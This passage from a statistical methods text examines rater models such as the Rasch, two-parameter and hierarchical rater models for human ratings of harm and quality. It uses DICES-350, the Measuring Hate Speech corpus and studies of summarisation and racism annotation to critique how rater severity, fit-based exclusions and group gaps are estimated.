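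When few shared comments link the groups, the comparison between them is very uncertain. If 25 people from each group in the example rated one shared comment, a 95% interval on the gap between the groups would extend about 1.2 logits either way. With 20 shared comments, it would extend about 0.3 logits either way, assuming independent answers and equal thresholds within each group.

The shared comments should also be typical of the whole set. If they are all racial insults, and one group sees more harm in racial insults than in other content, the model will treat that group as stricter on everything.

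Random assignment is another way to compare groups that rated different comments. If each group received a random sample from the same collection, the analyst can assume that the samples were equally harmful on average. Neither solution is necessary for DICES-350, because every rater judged every conversation.

### Checking the fit

Once the model is fitted, the analyst checks whether each rater's answers follow it. Two common measures, infit and outfit, compare the rater's answers with the model's predictions. If *x* is an answer, *E* is its expected value and *W* is its expected variance, then

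outfit = average of (*x* − *E*)²/*W*, and infit = Σ(*x* − *E*)² / Σ*W*.

Infit and outfit should both be about 1. A higher value means the rater's answers are noisier than the model predicts, and a lower value means they are more regular, which can happen when a rater keeps choosing the same option. A single surprising answer raises outfit more than infit.

For example, suppose a rater judges 20 comments. The model gives a 50% chance of a flag for ten of them, 95% for five and 5% for the other five. If the rater flags all five of the 95% comments and none of the 5% comments, outfit is 0.53 and infit is 0.85. If the rater instead flags only four of the 95% comments, outfit rises to 1.47 but infit only to 1.15. Outfit can therefore make a careful rater look erratic because of one slip on an obvious comment.

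The next check is whether the answer categories are in order. Each step should be higher than the one before, so that "strongly agree" requires more harm than "agree". If the steps in the three-answer question above were 1 and −1 instead of −1 and 1, "somewhat" would not be the most likely answer at any level of harm. The usual remedy is to merge that category with a neighbour. Disordered steps can mean that raters don't distinguish between the options, but they can also occur because few people chose one of them.

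High agreement doesn't replace these checks. Eckes (2017) points out in *Rater effects* that agreement statistics give no information about individual raters. Low agreement isn't necessarily a problem. Kennedy and colleagues note that two raters with very different thresholds should give different answers to the same comment if each is consistent.

### Comparing groups

After these checks, the analyst can compare the groups' average *α*. As with *c*, the interval on the difference has to reflect the number of raters as well as the number of ratings. If the analyst fits parts of the data separately, they should hold the question difficulties fixed across the fits, as Sachdeva and colleagues did when they compared raters' severities on comments about different racial groups.

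Like *c*, *α* combines the rater's own threshold with any general perceptual shift, and the model can't separate the two, so a lower average *α* does not show that a group has a lower standard for harm. An average can also hide a difference between groups that exists only for some content, but interaction terms can reveal it.

The estimates are also relative to the pool, because the model compares raters with one another and not with an outside standard. Eckes describes this as an internal frame of reference. If most raters fail to recognise a coded insult, comments containing it will get a low *θ*, and the few raters who recognise it will seem strict or seem to misfit the model.

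Niu and colleagues say in their abstract that the model showed differences in rater severity and problems with the rating scale in DICES. But in the introduction they describe their example as three senior scientists rating 40 junior ones, so readers should check which data each result comes from before relying on it.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy and colleagues built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus for this model. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Hate speech makes up perhaps 1% of online comments, so they used predictive models to find and oversample comments likely to be hateful or supportive of a group.

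Raters answered ten questions about each comment that mentioned an identity group. The questions cover different levels of hatefulness, and their estimated difficulties follow roughly the expected order: sentiment (−2.62), respect (−2.26), attacking or defending (−1.10), insult (−0.94), inferior or superior status (−0.51), dehumanisation (0.61), humiliation (0.63), hate speech (0.86), violence (2.22) and genocide (3.11). These values sum to 0 because the scale's zero point is the average difficulty.

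One hostile comment, which told an immigrant to learn the language, got a *θ* of 1.18. By the formula, a rater with an *α* of 0 has a 58% chance of calling it hate speech. The chance is 75% for a rater with an *α* of −0.8 and 38% for one with an *α* of 0.8. With only three or four raters, the majority could easily label the comment either way.

The researchers planned the links between raters in advance. Each rater received 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set that covered different levels of hatefulness, and the other 20 were new comments, each of which went to about four raters. Each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. The network connected all raters and comments, with an average distance of 3.6 steps and a maximum of 6.

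The rating form also underlined known slurs and noted which group each might target. This was meant to reduce differences in what raters knew. It probably also reduced real differences between groups of raters in how well they recognise coded insults, so the corpus may understate how much those groups differ without this help.

Raters did not use all the answer options consistently, so the researchers merged some of them to improve the model's fit. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the recoding kept five answer levels for sentiment and respect, but left four for insult and for attacking or defending, three for humiliation, and two for each of the other five questions. Krippendorff's alpha had been below 0.5 on all ten questions before the change, and agreement rose on every one afterward. Fewer categories give raters fewer ways to disagree, so the increase does not prove that the merged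 answers measure harm better. It does suggest that raters made little use of the distinction between "agree" and "strongly agree" when asked whether a comment called for genocide.

The ten questions fit the model well, with infit from 0.85 to 1.10 and outfit from 0.89 to 1.19, within the usual range of 0.7 to 1.3. Average scores also rose across the levels of hatefulness that the researchers had defined in advance, although some neighbouring levels had almost the same average.

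Kennedy and colleagues show the raters' thresholds in a histogram and report a reliability of 0.94, but they don't give a standard deviation. A reliability of 0.94 means that 94% of the variance in the estimated thresholds comes from real differences between raters and 6% from estimation error, so the real standard deviation was about four times the typical error. A typical error of 0.2 logits, for example, would imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 logits, and an error of 0.1 would imply about 0.4.

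The reliability estimate of 0.94 is probably somewhat too high. The model treats a person's ten answers about a comment as separate pieces of evidence, but someone who finds a comment offensive overall may score it higher on every question. Eckes calls this an illusory halo. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a model for such bundles of answers would give a more accurate estimate.

### Does removing misfitting raters discard dissent?

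Before the final fit, Kennedy and colleagues excluded raters with an infit below 0.37 or above 1.9, and raters who reported an identity group in fewer than 20% of their comments. This removed 24% of the raters and left 8,472. They also excluded raters who finished too quickly, skipped too many demographic questions, connected from outside the United States or through a proxy, or had extreme severity estimates, which left 7,619.

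Sachdeva and colleagues list similar rules, including the one for extreme severity, but report a final count of 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments. Because the two accounts differ, anyone who reuses the corpus should state which raters they kept.

Some of the exclusions are easy to defend. The number of comments in which a rater reported an identity group had two peaks, at 19 of 26 and at 1 of 26. Every batch contained at least six comments that clearly concerned a group, and reporting no group let a rater skip most of the remaining questions. Raters near the lower peak were therefore probably saving time rather than expressing an unusual view.

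The infit rule is harder to judge because a high value can mean either carelessness or disagreement. To get a sense of what the rule removes, suppose raters answer one yes/no question about equal numbers of comments with a *θ* of −2, 0 and 2. The table shows the average infit that different kinds of rater would get.

| Rater | Expected infit |
|---|---|
| Follows the model | 1.00 |
| Sees 2 logits more harm in half of the comments at each level | 1.13 |
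| Sees 4 logits more harm in half of the comments at each level | 1.46 |
| Flags at random | 2.26 |
| Ranks the comments in reverse order | 3.52 |

An infit cutoff of 1.9 would usually keep raters who see much more harm in one kind of content, such as comments about their own group. It would remove both raters who answer at random and raters whose whole ranking of comments differs sharply from the pool's, and infit alone can't distinguish these two groups. A good fit is also weak evidence that a rater shares the pool's views, since in the example even a difference of 2 logits on half of the comments barely changes infit.

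Removing people with extreme severity is the most questionable rule. Someone who calls nearly everything hateful, or nearly nothing, may have answered carefully and consistently. Excluding them makes the thresholds look more alike than they were. If one group has more of them, it also shrinks the gap between the groups. Excluding raters from DICES for giving uniform labels carried a similar risk.

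The approach seems to treat poorly fitting data in two conflicting ways. Rasch analysts hold that data should fit the model, which encourages them to remove data that doesn't. But Sachdeva and Boudol also argue that a poor fit is information about the raters, the questions or the concept, rather than a problem to fix by changing the model. In this corpus, over 80% of the annotators were White, so the researchers judged each person's fit against a ranking of comments that came largely from White raters.

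An analyst can test whether screening has removed dissent by comparing the share of each group that the rules exclude. The analyst can also restore the raters excluded only by the severity rule, refit the model, and see whether the gap between groups changes. A third check is whether misfitting raters from the same group made the same surprising judgments about the same comments. If they did, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because random errors would fall on different comments.

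### An adjusted ranking of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to data from OpenAI's research on training summarisation models with human feedback. In their dataset, 15 trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 model variants, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Raters scored factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. Because these ratings measure quality rather than harm, a severe rater in this study is one who gives low marks.

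Agreement was modest on the 371 summaries that had at least two raters. Quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. But raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time. Most raters gave many 7s, which makes chance agreement likely and so lowers kappa.

Raters 4, 10 and 12 were relatively severe, while raters 2, 6 and 8 were lenient. Rater 10 also tended to avoid the ends of the scale. The researchers detected this by giving each rater separate steps between scores. A rater with widely spaced steps gives middle scores over a large range of quality.

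Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking. Among the models, T5 had the highest average raw score, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. An item response model without rater terms moved the human-feedback model to second place. Adding rater terms put that model and a smaller one also trained with human feedback ahead of all the other models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to severe raters, including rater 10, who had scored the larger human-feedback model.

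This explanation is plausible, but the comparison has a problem. The researchers fitted a separate model for each of the 19 sources because they could not estimate a joint model with a term for source. Each fit has its own zero point. If the average rater's severity is 0 in every fit, a source that only harsh raters scored will still look bad, because the model treats those raters as average. Comparing sources would require holding the rater severities or question difficulties constant across the fits, and the paper describes no such step. The researchers could have fitted one model to all the summaries, without a term for source, which would have put the summaries on the same scale, and then averaged the results for each source.

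The size of the change is also surprising. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If so, a harsh rater would lower every source's average by a similar amount. Coverage can't have been complete, since 6,312 ratings of 639 articles come to fewer than ten per article, but it's unclear whether it was uneven enough to change the ranking this much.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept, and they did not test whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate than the raw one. Simulations offer better evidence that modelling raters can improve accuracy, because the true scores are known. Eckes describes a simulation by Casabianca and Edward Wolfe in which a related model gave more accurate results than the observed scores. Adding questions improved accuracy much more than adding raters per response. But simulated raters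 follow their designers' assumptions, which real raters may not. A useful test for real harm ratings would be to have a new, balanced group of raters judge the same comments and see whether the adjusted scores or the raw averages predict their answers better.

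## Letting raters differ in discrimination and use of the scale

Because the many-facet Rasch model gives all raters the same slope, a noisy rater looks strict on harmless items and lenient on harmful ones. The estimate of that rater's overall strictness therefore depends on the mix of items. Suppose raters P and Q both have a 50% chance of flagging a comment whose latent harm is one standard deviation above average, but P is much better than Q at telling more harmful comments from less harmful ones.

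| Latent harm | P flags | Q flags |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 0 | 2% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 76% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 92% |

If harm follows a bell curve centered on 0, P flags 19% of comments and Q flags 28%. A model that matched these rates but gave both raters the same intermediate slope would place P's 50% point at about 1.16 and Q's at about 0.75, so Q would wrongly seem to need less harm before flagging. If the average harm is 2 instead, P flags 81% and Q flags 72%, and P would wrongly seem to need less harm.

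Most safety datasets contain more harmless than harmful material. If many raters in a group are noisy, perhaps because they are working in a second language, the group will therefore tend to look strict.

### The two-parameter model

The two-parameter model gives each rater a separate slope. For a yes/no question, the probability that rater *j* flags an item with latent harm *θ* is

P(flag) = Φ(*λ<sub>j</sub>θ* − *γ<sub>j</sub>*).

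The discrimination *λ<sub>j</sub>* measures how steeply the chance of a flag rises with harm. The intercept *γ<sub>j</sub>* sets the chance of a flag when *θ* is 0. The rater has a 50% chance of flagging at *θ* = *γ<sub>j</sub>*/*λ<sub>j</sub>*, the flagging point. Rater P has a *λ* of 2 and a *γ* of 2, and rater Q has 0.7 for both, so each has a flagging point of 1. Comparing only their *γ* values would wrongly suggest that P needs far more harm than Q before flagging.

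The harm scale has no natural unit. As *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes, an analyst can stretch the scale and divide every discrimination by the same factor without changing any probability. Analysts usually set the mean of *θ* to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so discriminations from separate fits aren't comparable. If the same people rated a second set of comments that varied twice as much in harm, their *λ* values would double.

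The model has the same form as the equation used earlier to separate a rater's own threshold *k* from a perceptual shift *b*, with *γ* equal to *k* − *b*. Slopes therefore don't help to tell a different standard from a general difference in perception. Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, had already related a model of yes/no ratings to both signal detection and item response theory. If all harmful items are at *θ<sub>H</sub>* and all harmless ones at *θ<sub>S</sub>*, the two sets of parameters are linked by

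*d′* = *λ*(*θ<sub>H</sub>* − *θ<sub>S</sub>*) and *c* = *γ* − *λ*(*θ<sub>H</sub>* + *θ<sub>S</sub>*)/2.

With harmful items at 1.5 and harmless ones at −0.5, P has a *d′* of 4 and a *c* of 1, while Q has a *d′* of 1.4 and a *c* of 0.35. P and Q have the same flagging point, so *c*/*d′* is 0.25 for both. This ratio is the flagging point's distance from the midpoint between harmful and harmless items, divided by the gap between them. Q's lower *c* again makes Q look stricter because *c*, like *γ*, measures the threshold in units of the rater's own noise. When groups differ in sensitivity, an analyst should compare *c*/*d′* as well as *c*, though the ratio becomes unstable when *d′* is close to 0.

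Real items also vary in harm within each class, which lowers *d′*. If *λ* is 2 and the classes are 1 apart, *d′* is 2 when all items in a class are equally harmful, but 1.41 when harm within each class has a standard deviation of 0.5.

### Ratings with several steps

The graded response model extends this approach to ordinal scores. In the version that *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies to language models,

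P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*α<sub>j</sub>*(*θ* − *β<sub>jk</sub>*)]).

Here *α<sub>j</sub>* is the rater's discrimination, and the cutoff *β<sub>jk</sub>* is the amount of harm at which the rater has a 50% chance of giving a score of *k* or higher. With two answers, each rater has one cutoff and the formula becomes the logistic form of the two-parameter model. The average of a rater's cutoffs describes strictness, and the distances between them describe use of the scale.

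Suppose two raters, R and S, score harm from 0 to 3, each with a discrimination of 2. R's cutoffs are 0, 1 and 2, and S's are −1, 1 and 3, so both sets average 1. For an item with a harm of 2, R gives the top score 50% of the time and S only 12%. For an item with a harm of 0, R gives a score above 0 half the time and S does so 88% of the time. S would look more lenient than R if an analyst counted only 3s as flags, and stricter if the analyst counted every score above 0.

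The Rasch model can also let raters use the scale differently. Giving each rater their own steps *τ<sub>jk</sub>*, in place of the shared steps *τ<sub>k</sub>*, lets S have wider steps than R while discrimination stays equal. Adding a slope for each rater as well gives the generalised partial credit model. When raters answer several questions, each combination of rater and question could have its own slope, but 100 raters and ten questions would then require 1,000 slopes. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) instead models the logarithm of the slope as the sum of a rater term and a question term, which requires about 110 terms.

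In a 2017 paper, Margaret Wu fitted all three kinds of Rasch-type model to essay marks from a university entrance exam. Twenty raters marked 886 essays from 0 to 8, with two raters per essay. Raters differed enough in overall strictness to change an essay's expected mark by more than one point. Strictness was only weakly related to discrimination, with a correlation of 0.09 when four raters with extreme slopes were excluded. Using the whole scale did not guarantee good discrimination either. One rater used the full range of marks but had a slope of only 1.38, while the harshest rater rarely gave the top two marks and had a slope of 2.52.

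The four extreme slopes were between 15 and 24, and the other 16 were between 0.85 and 4.47. Wu suggests that such highly discriminating raters may be the best ones, but the four slopes are weak evidence of exceptional skill. Each rater marked only about 89 essays, and each essay had only one other mark. With so little data, an essay's estimated quality can follow one rater's marks, which makes that rater look almost perfect.

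### Inferring the true category

All these models treat each rating as separate evidence about an item's overall harm, which exaggerates precision when several raters answer the same questions. If 50 people rather than five agree that a comment is insulting, we can be more confident that it is insulting, but we learn little more about how hateful it is overall.

Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, solved this problem for school exams by adding a level. In terms of harm ratings, an item's latent harm first determines a true category *ξ* for each question, which nobody observes. Each rater then reports that category with some error. The probability that rater *j* gives a score of *k* is proportional to

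exp(−[*k* − (*ξ* + *φ<sub>j</sub>*)]² / (2*ψ<sub>j</sub>*²)).

The bias *φ<sub>j</sub>* shifts the rater's scores up or down, so a rater who is strict about harm has a positive *φ*, whereas a severe exam marker has a negative one. The variability *ψ<sub>j</sub>* measures how inconsistent the rater is. On a mathematics test in Florida, Rater 13 had a bias of −0.07 and a variability of 0.43, which gives an 87% chance of correctly scoring a response whose true score is 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Rater 16 had a bias of −0.25 and a variability of 0.72, which gives a 52% chance.

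Suppose raters answer ten questions about a comment. The true answers vary around its overall harm with a standard deviation of 1, and the raters add noise of the same size. With four raters, the standard error of the comment's harm is √(1/10 + 1/40), or 0.35, but treating all 40 answers as independent gives 0.22. With 100 raters, the standard error is 0.32, but assuming independence gives 0.04. This difference matters for the reference comments in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which each have at least 500 ratings.

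Patz and colleagues simulated three raters scoring 500 students on five questions. The many-facet Rasch model's 95% intervals contained the true difficulty of only two of the five questions, while the hierarchical model's contained all five. The Rasch model also pulled its estimates for extreme students towards the middle. The weakest student had a true ability of −5.64, but the Rasch interval ran from −4.11 to −1.97. The simulation favoured the hierarchical model, which had generated the data, so the Florida scores are better evidence. On those scores, the hierarchical model had a much lower Bayesian information criterion than the Rasch model (35,198 compared with 55,667), despite having 38 more parameters. The criterion penalises extra parameters, and lower values indicate a better model.

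The "true" category is the rater pool's consensus, so a rater's estimated variability can depend on who else is in the pool. Rater 36 seemed almost perfectly consistent in an analysis of three questions, with an estimated variability of 0.05. When the researchers added scores from other raters and questions, the estimate rose to 0.37. They attribute the increase to disagreement between Rater 36 and the added raters.

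DeCarlo, Kim and Johnson (2011), in *A Hierarchical Rater Model for Constructed Responses*, replaced the bias and variability terms with a signal detection model. The software documentation for *Hierarchical Rater Model Based on Signal Detection Theory (HRM-SDT)* gives the formula as

P(score ≥ *k*) = *G*(*d<sub>j</sub>η* − *c<sub>jk</sub>*),

where *G* is the logistic function, *η* is the true category, *d<sub>j</sub>* is the rater's ability to tell neighbouring categories apart, and *c<sub>jk</sub>* is a cutoff. Each rater can have unevenly spaced cutoffs, which a single bias term can't represent. The software also reports *c*/*d*, which shows where each cutoff lies between the categories.

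Suppose two raters assigning a yes/no harm label both have a *d* of 3, with cutoffs of 1.5 and 0.5. The first flags 82% of harmful items and 18% of harmless ones. The second, who is stricter, flags 92% and 38%. This is signal detection analysis with inferred reference labels. For a single yes/no question, it needs at least three raters, because two raters' answers provide three independent proportions for five unknowns: the share of harmful items and two parameters for each rater. Three raters provide seven proportions for seven unknowns.

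The model assumes that a rater separates every pair of neighbouring categories equally well. But a safety rater might easily tell harmless from mildly harmful replies and struggle to tell serious harm from extreme harm. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) relaxes this assumption.

### Two scales of racism

*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-parameter model to study differences between annotators of racist content. Ten people with minimal training each labelled the same 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. The number of comments they labelled racist ranged from 379 for Annotator 1 to 1,575 for Annotator 10. They unanimously labelled 23.8% of the comments as not racist and 5.2% as racist. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389, which the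 researchers take as evidence that the annotators interpreted the comments in several ways.

But differences in strictness can produce low agreement too. If Annotator 10 had flagged every comment that Annotator 1 flagged, plus 1,196 others, the two annotators' answers would fit a single ranking of comments perfectly, but their alpha would still be only 0.09.

The model provides better evidence. It allows several harm scales, assigns each annotator to exactly one, and estimates the number of scales from the data. This produced two clusters, of six and four annotators, whose scales had a correlation of 0.60. The last two columns below are derived from the published parameters.

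| Annotator | Cluster | *λ* | *γ* | Flagging point (*γ*/*λ*) | Expected share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1.47 | 2.03 | 1.38 | 13% |
| 4 | First | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 27% |
| 5 | First | 2.25 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 28% |
| 6 | First | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 46% |
| 7 | First | 1.47 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 49% |
| 9 | First | 1.68 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 52% |
| 2 | Second | 1.53 | 1.68 | 1.10 | 18% |
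| 3 | Second | 1.67 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 21% |
| 8 | Second | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 49% |
| 10 | Second | 1.42 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 53% |

Cucco and colleagues describe *γ* as the point on the harm scale where an annotator is equally likely to flag a comment or not, but that point is *γ*/*λ*. Annotator 5 has a slightly higher *γ* than Annotator 4 but a lower flagging point, and so flags more comments. The difference is small, and the intervals for the two annotators overlap.

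Strictness does not explain the clusters, so comparing flag rates alone would not reveal them. Both clusters include people who flag about half of the comments and people who flag far fewer. The average expected share of comments flagged is 36% in the first cluster and 35% in the second.

If annotators differed only in their thresholds, they would all rank the comments in the same order of harm, apart from noise, because moving a threshold changes how many comments a person flags but not their order. But with a correlation of 0.60 and bell-shaped distributions, the two scales put about 30% of pairs of comments in opposite orders. Differences in discrimination can't explain these reversals either, because a noisy annotator's answers still depend on the same underlying order.

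An analyst can look for the same pattern without fitting the whole model by computing tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how closely two raters' underlying impressions agree regardless of their thresholds. Given the discriminations in the table, the correlation between Annotators 4 and 8 would be about 0.79 if they shared one scale and about 0.47 if they used two.

The clusters could produce two scales even if they perceive racism in the same way, because an annotator's threshold may depend on the content. For example, someone reluctant to call a political opinion racist would order the comments differently from someone without that reluctance. Cucco and colleagues report that comments on which the clusters disagreed contained more political terms than those that both judged not racist. The two scales are therefore evidence against a single threshold per person, but not against thresholds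 that vary with the content.

Cucco and colleagues compare a model with correlated scales to one with uncorrelated scales, using the log pseudo-marginal likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts each observation from the others. The value was −11,385 for correlated scales and −14,038 for uncorrelated ones, where higher is better. This shows that the scales are related, but it doesn't directly test two scales against one. The evidence for two scales comes from the clustering method, which could have put everyone in one cluster but did not. That method also forces each annotator into a single cluster, even if the person's judgments draw on both scales. Comparing the result with a single-scale model that allowed different slopes would have strengthened the evidence.

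The study can't show that different social groups use the two scales. The annotators had similar backgrounds, and they were clustered by their answers, not their identities. Even if all four people in the second cluster were women, ten people are too few to show how common each scale is among women or men. If the annotators were a random sample of some population, finding that six of the ten used the first scale would be consistent with anywhere from about 26% to 88% of that population using it. The 3,000 comments make the estimates for each annotator precise but don't narrow this range.

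### Choosing a model

A sensible approach is to start with equal slopes, then add separate slopes, separate steps and a second scale one at a time, keeping each addition only if it improves predictions of held-out ratings. For example, the analyst can hide a random 20% of each rater's answers, fit every model to the rest, and sum the log probabilities each model assigns to the hidden answers. Hiding scattered answers, rather than whole raters or items, leaves enough data to estimate every parameter.

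For comparison, predicting each answer in the racism data only from the annotator's overall flag rate would give a total of about −18,000. That is equivalent to giving each of the 30,000 observed labels a probability of 55%. By the same conversion, the probability is 63% for uncorrelated scales and 68% for correlated ones.

Estimating a separate slope for each rater also requires many ratings per rater. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for a rater with a *λ* of 1 and a *γ* of 0, assuming that every item's harm is already known and that these values follow a bell curve.

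| Ratings by this person | Margin on *γ* | Margin on *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.63 | ±0.84 |
| 50 | ±0.40 | ±0.53 |
| 100 | ±0.28 | ±0.38 |
| 350 | ±0.15 | ±0.20 |

Discrimination takes nearly twice as many ratings as *γ* to estimate equally well. With 20 ratings per rater, as in the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, an individual's slope is almost unknown. The 350 ratings per person in DICES-350 are enough for a useful estimate. The real margins of error are wider because the harm of the items is also uncertain. The Florida data show a similar pattern for bias. In one analysis, the 95% interval ran from −1.16 to −0.26 for a rater with 70 ratings and from −0.13 to 0.01 for a rater with 915.

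When ratings are scarce, a prior distribution can prevent implausible slope estimates, which probably occurred in Wu's data. Analysts usually choose a prior in which raters' slopes vary around a common average, and they estimate the amount of variation from the data. Suppose slopes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the estimate from one rater's answers alone is 1.6. The combined estimate would be about 1.2 if the rater had given 20 ratings and about 1.5 if the rater had given 350.

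A prior can also hide the difference an analyst wants to measure. If the prior has one average for all raters, the model pulls a small group's estimates towards the majority's. Each group should therefore have its own average for both slope and flagging point. Cucco and colleagues require every slope to be positive, which is reasonable for most raters but makes it impossible to detect someone who read the scale backwards.

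Before trusting the results, the analyst should test the model on simulated ratings with known parameters, using the same pattern of who rated what. In Zhou's *Studies of Extensions of HRM-SDT for Constructed Responses*, simulations of the signal detection rater model recovered the parameters very accurately when every rater scored everything, but less accurately when each rater scored only part of the material. DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, also used simulations to check incomplete designs. A second simulation should give both groups identical slopes and flagging points. If the estimates still show a gap as large as the one in the real data, the design may have produced the real gap.

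Careless answers need a separate check because, as Cucco and colleagues note, their model assumes a genuine judgment every time. A rater who gets tired and stops reading may miss even blatant racism, and this will appear as low discrimination in the two-parameter model. The researchers suggest adding a floor and a ceiling to the probability of a flag, which means estimating up to two more parameters.

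### Does a better fit justify more parameters?

Many Rasch analysts object to separate slopes even when they improve the fit. Sachdeva and Boudol describe Rasch measurement as a distinct tradition committed to invariance, meaning that comparisons between raters should not depend on which items they judged, and comparisons between items should not depend on who judged them. Unequal slopes break this rule, because two raters swap places as the stricter one where their curves cross, at

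*θ* = (*γ*<sub>1</sub> − *γ*<sub>2</sub>)/(*λ*<sub>1</sub> − *λ*<sub>2</sub>).

For P and Q this happens at a harm of 1.

Separate slopes also give some raters more influence than others. In the logistic version of the two-parameter model, a rater's flag counts towards an item's estimated harm in proportion to the rater's slope, so P's flags would count almost three times as much as Q's. That is desirable if Q is careless. But the model estimates discrimination from how well a rater's answers fit the pool's ranking, so a minority that sees a different kind of harm may get low slopes and lose influence over the estimates. Mishra and colleagues' objection to a common scale is therefore more serious for models with separate slopes.

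The main objection to assuming equal slopes is that raters' slopes may still differ. If P and Q discriminate differently, a Rasch model can't represent the difference, and the estimated gap in their strictness changes with the mix of items. Wu adds that a programme that monitors only strictness may retrain its most discriminating raters because their scores differ from everyone else's. Allowing separate slopes raised the estimated reliability of the essay marks from 0.858 to 0.892, though the four extreme slopes may have contributed to the increase.

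Letting raters differ in sensitivity seems right for anyone trying to explain a gap between groups, because a model that rules out such differences can't test for them. The Rasch model is still the better choice when raters' slopes are similar or there are too few ratings to estimate them. If slopes clearly differ, the analyst should report the gap at several levels of harm rather than as a single number. How to score the items is a separate decision, so an analyst can use different slopes to study the raters and still give every rater's judgment equal weight in the final labels.

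## Testing whether a group gap depends on the content

A single number accurately describes the gap between two groups only if they differ equally on every kind of content. If one group reacts more strongly to racial insults but not to bad medical advice, the average will understate the gap on insults and overstate it on medical advice. Psychometricians call this differential rater functioning: a rater's or group's threshold changes with the kind of content or the group that the content targets. An analyst can test for it by adding a term for this change to the rater model.

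### The group-by-content term

For a yes/no question, the Rasch model with the extra term is

ln(odds of a flag) = *θ<sub>n</sub>* − *α<sub>j</sub>* + *μ<sub>gm</sub>*.

Here *θ<sub>n</sub>* is the item's latent harm, *α<sub>j</sub>* is the rater's threshold, and *μ<sub>gm</sub>* is the extra tendency of group *g* to flag content of type *m*. If every *μ* is 0, the gap between two groups is the same for all content. The invented example below shows flag rates with a constant gap and with a gap that depends on the content.

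| | Group A | Group B, gap of 0.7 logits on everything | Group B, gap of 1.5 on racial insults and 0.3 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 10% | 18% | 13% |
| Racial insults | 30% | 46% | 66% |
| Political claims | 50% | 67% | 57% |
| All content | 30% | 44% | 45% |

Group B's overall flag rate is almost the same in both cases. Comparing percentages by content type can also mislead. A constant gap of 0.7 logits amounts to 8 percentage points on medical advice and 17 on political claims, so an analyst comparing percentage points would find an interaction that isn't in the model.

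If the gap between two groups is the same across all types of content, it could come from a general difference in thresholds or a uniform shift in perception, and ratings can't separate the two. A gap that varies with content rules out a single constant offset, but it doesn't show that the groups perceive the content differently. One group may see more harm in racial insults than the other does, or it may see the same harm and apply a lower threshold to them.

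The test also can't show which group is unusual, because the model attributes any reaction the groups share to the content's latent harm. In the last column, the gap is 1.2 logits larger on racial insults than on other content. Group B could be reacting especially strongly to the insults, or Group A especially weakly.

Differences in discrimination can produce a false interaction. Like raters P and Q, two groups can have the same flagging point but different slopes. The group with the flatter slope will then flag more than the other on mild topics and less on harsh ones, even though neither group treats any topic specially. An analyst can guard against this by giving each group its own slope or by comparing topics on equally harmful items.

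### Race and topic in DICES-350

Niu and colleagues (2025) applied a model of this kind to DICES-350. They predicted whether a rater would call a conversation unsafe from the rater's race and gender, the topic, and the interactions of race and gender with topic. Each rater and each conversation also had its own intercept. They sorted the conversations into seven topics and the raters into three racial groups, combining the 58 raters who were neither Asian nor White as "other".

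Asian raters called 39.1% of conversations unsafe, compared with 33.9% for the "other" group and 28.7% for White raters. The model's coefficient for White raters relative to Asian raters was −1.05 logits (*p* = 0.025), with a 95% interval from about −1.97 to −0.13. The coefficient for the "other" group was −0.73 (*p* = 0.059).

In a model with interactions, the coefficient for race normally applies only to the baseline topic, which here was gender and sexual content, so it is not an overall gap. The gap on any other topic is that coefficient plus the interaction for that topic. The last column below gives this sum for the three interactions that Niu and colleagues highlight.

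| Raters compared with Asian raters | Topic | Gap on gender and sexual content | Interaction | *p* | Gap on this topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Health | −1.05 | +0.68 | 0.076 | −0.37 |
| Other | Miscellaneous | −0.73 | +0.57 | 0.013 | −0.16 |
| Other | Political | −0.73 | +0.47 | 0.062 | −0.26 |

By the model's estimates, White raters flagged health conversations less readily than Asian raters did, though the gap was smaller than on gender and sexual content. Niu and colleagues say that White raters showed increased sensitivity to health content, but the increase is only relative to gender and sexual content.

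The evidence for these interactions is weak. Three racial groups and seven topics give 12 race-by-topic terms, and only one had a *p*-value below 0.05. If race and topic did not interact, 12 independent tests would produce at least one *p*-value of 0.013 or lower about 15% of the time. In GRASP, Prabhakaran and colleagues report results with and without the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those an analyst accepts. With 12 tests and a 5% limit, the correction compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.004, the next with 0.008, and so on. None of the three interactions passes. A single joint test of all 12 terms would have been more informative.

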